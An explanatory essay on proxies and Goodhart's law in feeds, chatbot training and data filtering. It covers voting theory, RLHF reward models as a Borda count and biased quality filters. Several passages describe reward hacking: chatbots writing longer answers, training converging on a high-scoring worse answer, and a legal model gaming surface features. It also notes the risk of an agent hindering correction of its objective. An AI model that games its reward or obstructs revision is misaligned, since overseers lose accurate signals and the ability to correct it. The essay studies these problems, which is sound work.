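Tournesol's software picks the videos with the highest scores, and many automated systems outside feeds and search engines select things in much the same way. Filters choose the text that language models learn from, and training pushes a chatbot towards the kinds of answers people preferred. Each system selects whatever scores highest on a proxy, and the proxy differs from what the designers wanted. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, treat this as a general problem and often write it as

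Proxy = goal + error

A scoring error that hardly matters for an average item can matter a great deal when a system picks only the highest-scoring items, because the system is more likely to pick an item if an error has raised its score.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The examples in the table are from feeds.

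| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | The top-scoring posts include many that just have a striking picture |
| Extremal | The proxy and the goal come apart at extreme values | Ten minutes of viewing suggests interest, but ten hours suggests the viewer fell asleep |
| Causal | The designer raises the proxy in a way that doesn't raise the goal | Autoplay increases viewing time without making the videos more interesting |
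| Adversarial | Other people exploit the proxy for their own ends | Authors plant annoying questions to collect replies |

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the adversarial kind with a story, possibly a legend, about colonial officials in India who paid a reward for dead cobras until people began breeding cobras to collect it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a chatbot example of the causal kind. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a program that scores answers may learn to reward length. A chatbot trained on those scores will then write longer answers that are no better.

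The variants need different remedies. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with AI agents, suggests that statistics can largely handle the regressional kind, since a designer who knows how noisy a measurement is can expect less from a high score. Tournesol is similarly cautious, letting five enthusiastic fans raise a video's score only to 5. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate, because data about ordinary viewing don't show what ten hours of viewing indicates.

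### Picking the top 1 per cent

The regressional kind is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a platform wants to show the best 1 per cent of its posts. Every post has some quality and some mere appeal, and the two are independent. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0. Quality has a standard deviation of 1, and appeal has a standard deviation of *s*. The platform can measure only their sum, so it shows the 1 per cent of posts with the highest sums. Then

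Average quality of the chosen posts = 2.67 / √(1 + *s*²)

The top 1 per cent of any bell curve averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The sum has a standard deviation of √(1 + *s*²), so the chosen posts' scores average 2.67 × √(1 + *s*²). Quality accounts for 1/(1 + *s*²) of the variation in the sum and the same share of the chosen posts' average score.

| Standard deviation of appeal | Average quality, top 1% | Average quality, top 0.01% |
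|---|---|---|
| 0 (the platform scores quality itself) | 2.67 | 3.96 |
| 1 (appeal varies as much as quality) | 1.88 | 2.80 |
| 3 (appeal varies three times as much) | 0.84 | 1.25 |

In the last row, the top 1 per cent of posts have an average score of 8.43, of which 7.59 is appeal and 0.84 is quality. A post with a quality of 0.84 is better than about 80 per cent of all posts, but the platform was trying to find posts better than 99 per cent.

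Even so, choosing more strictly improves quality in every row. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this pattern "benign". The proxy becomes less and less useful for telling which of the chosen items are better, but the goal keeps rising. The paper's proof for bell curves assumes that the goal varies more than the error. When the two are independent, as here, the formula gives the same result for any *s*.

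The result is much worse if a few posts have enormous appeal. Suppose one post in a thousand is sensational, with an appeal of 100, and the rest have an appeal of 0. The top 1 per cent will include all the sensational posts, whose average quality is 0, and the best of the ordinary ones. Its average quality will be about 2.4. But the top 0.1 per cent will consist entirely of sensational posts, so its average quality will be 0, no better than a random selection.

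In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Tournesol co-founder Hoang prove that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. They call Goodhart's law "weak" when pushing the proxy too far is useless for the goal and "strong" when it is harmful. It would be harmful in the example if sensational posts were also worse than average. A handful of posts attract far more attention than the rest, so feeds may well have this problem, but confirming it would require measuring the errors in a particular score.

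### Objectives that leave something out

A proxy can also be wrong because it omits something people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when pursuing an incomplete objective does more harm than good. In one of their examples, the designers of a recommender care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value of a feed is the sum of the four. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective.

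Users' attention and the space on their screens are limited, so the system can't increase everything at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell represent this limit by requiring that the squares of the four amounts add up to no more than 100. The table shows one path the system could take from an invented starting point, with 0 as the lowest possible amount.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True value |
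|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 6.4 | 6.4 | 3 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises at every stage. The true value rises too at first, because the system uses spare capacity and corrects an imbalance, but it ends up lower than it started. A company that evaluated the system early would have concluded that the objective worked well.

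Their general result is that the true value will eventually fall below any level we name, whichever valued things the objective includes, as long as it omits at least one. This requires several assumptions:

- More of each valued thing is always better.
- Resources are limited, so that beyond some point more of one thing means less of another.
- Pushing far enough in any direction is either impossible or makes things worse overall.
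- The system pursues the same objective as far as it can.
- At least one omitted thing can fall low enough to do the damage.

The last assumption fails in the table, where nothing falls below 0 and the loss stops at 14.1. Real platforms also change their objectives long before reaching any limit. And the model excludes cases where something omitted from the objective supports something included in it. If people get bored with a monotonous feed and stop clicking, a system that maximizes clicks will preserve some diversity even though its objective doesn't mention it. The theorem is therefore a reason to watch what an objective leaves out, but it doesn't imply that every feed will become worthless.

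Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is to have the system hold constant everything its objective omits. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, but designers would have to protect things they may never have listed. The second is for people to keep revising the objective to include whatever currently matters most. This works in the model if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. Facebook's experience is discouraging, since the company took about three years to cut the weight of an angry reaction from five likes to zero.

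An objective can also go wrong by rewarding steps toward a goal as well as the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which reaching the real goal earns a large reward but takes a long time to repeat, while a step on the way earns a twentieth as much. If the system can collect 5 points at every moment by staying at that step, or 100 points every fifty moments by reaching the goal, it earns more by never reaching the goal. A news site that wants informed readers could have the same problem if its ranking system also gets a little credit for every headline they open.

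### Three readers and a voting cycle

Designers who don't trust their own list of what to value can ask people which items they prefer. But people disagree, and a majority's preferences may not form a consistent ranking. Suppose three readers rank three of the posts about the flood.

| Reader | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | Notice | Agency report | Column |
| Cousin abroad | Agency report | Column | Notice |
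| The columnist's admirer | Column | Notice | Agency report |

Two of the three readers prefer the notice to the agency report, two prefer the report to the column, and two prefer the column to the notice. Whichever post is ranked first, two readers would prefer the same other post in its place. Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. If the readers vote on the notice and the report and then put the winner against the column, the column wins. If they start with the column and the notice, the report wins.

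Such cycles, which Condorcet described in 1785, need not be common. If three readers ranked three posts at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations would produce one. But the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that no clever voting rule removes the underlying difficulty. Arrow's theorem, in its usual modern form, concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one collective ranking without cycles. With at least two voters and three options, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

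- If everyone ranks A above B, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B, and not on what anyone thinks of C.
- No one person's ranking always determines the result.

Voting can still be useful despite the theorem. If readers' views lie along a single line and each reader prefers posts closer to their own position, majority voting produces no cycles. Systems can also ask for ratings instead of rankings, as bridging does. Ratings indicate how strongly people feel, but to combine them someone has to decide how one person's "helpful" compares with another's.

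### How AI training counts votes

Companies face the same problem when they train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People see two answers to a request and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to build a *reward model*, a program that scores any answer. They usually build it with the Bradley–Terry formula, on which Tournesol's method is based. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

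The formula treats disagreement as random error around a single true score. But when people really want different things, fitting the scores amounts to holding a vote, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved what kind of vote it is. With unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score, the scores put answers in the order of their Borda count, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician:

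Borda count of an answer = average share of people who prefer it to each alternative

The fitting process adjusts each answer's score until its predicted win rate against all the alternatives equals its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

A small example shows how the Borda count handles disagreement. Three of five people prefer answer A to answer B, and two prefer B. The chatbot has also produced B2, a clumsier wording of B, which everyone ranks directly below B.

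| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to B2 | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| B2 | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B comes first, although a majority prefers A to either alternative. Without B2, A would have won by 60 per cent to 40. Adding a worse copy of B therefore changed the winner without changing anyone's opinion, which violates Arrow's second condition. Halpern and colleagues think this matters in practice because language models produce many rewordings of the same answer. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours, but someone must then decide how similar two answers have to be to count as close.

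People can also exploit the rule. If A's three supporters pretend to prefer B2 to B, B's count falls to 40 per cent and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who label data can have a reason to misreport their preferences in this way.

Developers can reverse the result by accident, because a step that looks like routine data cleaning changes the voting rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects keep only the majority's choice for each pair and discard the rest as noise. Training then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, so A comes first with two wins.

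The Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason chatbots can seem like "the safe average". An inoffensive answer is often what people want, but the rule can also leave out something that matters greatly to a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from wealthy families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for students from low-income families, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less often.

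Suppose that mentioning the grants makes an answer 1 point less useful to 80 per cent of users and 10 points more useful to the other 20 per cent. The average user gains 1.2 points (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), yet 80 per cent of comparisons favour the answer that leaves the grants out. The comparisons record which answer people prefer but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such data. They also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings could be dangerous, since it would favour whoever had the most extreme preferences.

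Real reward models must also score answers that nobody has compared, so they have to calculate scores from features that answers share rather than score each answer independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple model of this kind can rank one answer below another even when everyone preferred the first.

One improvement is to ask each person for two comparisons instead of one, which can, under certain assumptions, reveal how strongly different groups feel. Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't reduce the comparisons to single scores, and it can handle a cycle by choosing at random. For the three readers, it would put each post first a third of the time. This is fair, but it doesn't help the resident much on days when the column is chosen.

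*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that developers should use voting theory to make these choices deliberately. But no voting rule can make up for asking the wrong people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors does not learn society's preferences.

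Even scores that everyone accepts are still a proxy for quality, and training can optimize for them too heavily. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a chatbot gives one of three answers, whose scores mix real quality with an irrelevant feature.

| Answer | How often the chatbot gives it before training | Real quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
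| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

A developer who checked a sample of ordinary answers would find that the scores track quality, because answer 3 rarely appears. But training for the highest score makes the chatbot give answer 3 every time, and average quality falls from 0.74 to 0.4. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a milder failure in an actual training run of a legal reasoning model. The proxy score, based on surface features of the answers, rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true score stayed near zero.

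### Choosing "high-quality" text for training

Before they learn from comparisons, language models learn from enormous collections of web pages, and developers usually filter out the pages they consider poor. Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3. OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish unfiltered web pages from a reference collection that included Wikipedia, books and pages linked in Reddit posts with enough upvotes. Each page received a score between 0 and 1 for how much it resembled the reference collection. The published sampling rule works out as

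Chance of keeping a page = 1 / (2 − score)⁹

The filter kept about 42 per cent of pages scoring 0.9 but less than 3 per cent of those scoring 0.5. "Quality" meant resemblance to writing that OpenAI's staff and Reddit's voters had already favoured.

Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt such a filter for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) and applied it to articles from US high school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores also did not match other reasonable measures of quality, such as the factual reliability of news sources and literary prizes.

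This could happen without OpenAI intending it. If people from wealthy, educated areas write more of the reference collection, or write more like it, the classifier will learn their style along with whatever else distinguishes the collection. The study does not show how much the filter changed the finished model, and a developer could reasonably reply that the purpose was to remove spam and gibberish, which may require losing some good writing. That is a reason to have a filter, but developers could still choose a reference collection with a wider range of writers.

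Later research found similar effects in other filters. In *AboutMe* (2024), Li Lucy and colleagues applied ten filters to websites whose creators had described themselves. Some of the quality filters acted more like topic filters, and software meant to keep only English pages missed English from some parts of the world.

Some newer filters state their criterion in words. For the FineWeb-Edu collection, released in 2024, researchers at Hugging Face had a language model rate pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a smaller classifier on the ratings and kept pages that scored at least 3. Models trained on these pages did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, which is good evidence that the filter helps with those abilities. It is much weaker evidence that the filter keeps enough dialogue, humour or dialect, because the tests barely cover them.

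When a training filter rejects a website, its writer has even less chance to object than someone whose posts are demoted. A columnist may notice a drop in readers, but the website's writer will probably never know about the rejection.

### Are recommender systems a test case for AI alignment?

Because the problems are similar, some researchers think that work on feeds could help with more powerful AI. Vendrov and Nixon made this argument in a 2019 essay for the effective altruism movement, which tries to identify where money and effort do the most good. They point out that recommender systems already have to withstand manipulation by well-funded groups, learn from limited feedback and infer what people want in the long run. Billions of people use these systems, so researchers could find out quickly whether an idea works.

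Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, describe how companies handled such problems. Designers notice something bad, such as clickbait, collect labelled examples of it, train a classifier on them, and use the classifier to adjust the ranking. This method works for many individual problems, but it usually starts after the harm is widespread, and it favours problems that designers and their friends notice. The paper says there is no single definition of value that a recommender should follow, and recommends involving the people affected.

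Drivers, donors, recipients and staff at a food-donation service helped design the system that assigned its deliveries. Researchers modeled each person's priorities and combined the models' rankings using the Borda count. They reported that the new system distributed food better and that people considered it fairer. The researchers chose the Borda count openly, whereas chatbot developers may be using it without knowing.

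An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender replied to Vendrov and Nixon, admitting to not knowing what "aligned" meant. The engineer argued that without a way to measure alignment, nobody could tell whether a change was an improvement. People surely preferred Netflix's recommendations to random ones, so in that basic sense the system was already aligned. Asking users what they wanted was difficult because few of them rated anything. If recommendations based on what people said they wanted made more of them cancel their subscriptions, it wasn't clear whether their statements or their cancellations showed what they really preferred.

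*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) used Netflix data to estimate that replacing personalized recommendations with random ones would cut engagement by 16 per cent, and that showing everyone the same popular titles would cut it by 12 per cent. The study measured engagement as the chance that someone plays anything at all, so these estimates don't show whether people are glad they watched.

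The engineer is right that a team needs something to measure, but "aligned" can have a meaning before anyone finds a single number for it. The audit of Twitter's feed identified a specific failure by asking people about individual tweets, without a complete theory of what they valued. Stray and colleagues suggest showing people a summary of their past month's use and asking how well it fits their goals. Their answers would be another proxy, and a company that rewarded its staff for good answers would soon face Goodhart's law again. But a team that compares several imperfect measurements can find errors it would miss by using only one.

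### Where feeds and other AI systems differ

The same mathematics often applies to systems that rank information and to chatbots. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models an algorithm that maximizes a total over many interactions with a person who has an impulsive and a reflective side. Whether that total is viewing time on a video site or human approval of a chatbot's answers, the system can learn to satisfy the impulsive side. Developers of both kinds of system also have to combine the wishes of people who disagree.

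A feed can choose only among existing posts, while a language model composes its own answers and can produce strange ones that nobody would have thought to test. Authors narrow this difference by writing new posts to suit the ranking, which *CHASE* (2026) studies across a population of publishers. But authors need time to learn what works, whereas a training run can try thousands of answers and reinforce whatever scores well.

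Mistakes are also easier to reverse in a feed than in an AI agent. If a reply weight is harmful, the company can change it that afternoon, and the formula can't prevent the change. An agent that can send money or delete files may do damage that correcting its objective won't undo. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy depends on people being able to revise the objective in time, and they stress that the system must not hinder the revision. Experience with feeds offers little guidance on keeping a system from doing so, because the main obstacles to changing a feed are the company's revenue and habits.

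Other AI systems have an easier task in some areas. A program can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, and tests can catch many errors in software. Nothing comparable can check whether a news feed gave a town the right mixture of warnings, reporting and argument. A method that works well for proofs may therefore not help with feeds, and vice versa.

Vendrov and Nixon were unsure how far the parallel goes. They guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1 to 10 per cent of the problem of aligning more general AI, but could imagine it being 0.1 or 90 per cent. In 2021 they added that the evidence of concrete harm from recommenders was quite weak. They also worried that well-aligned feeds could make people trust more powerful systems too readily, and that a tool for reducing anger could equally be used to increase it. Piccardi's team has since used one definition of hostility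 to do both on X.
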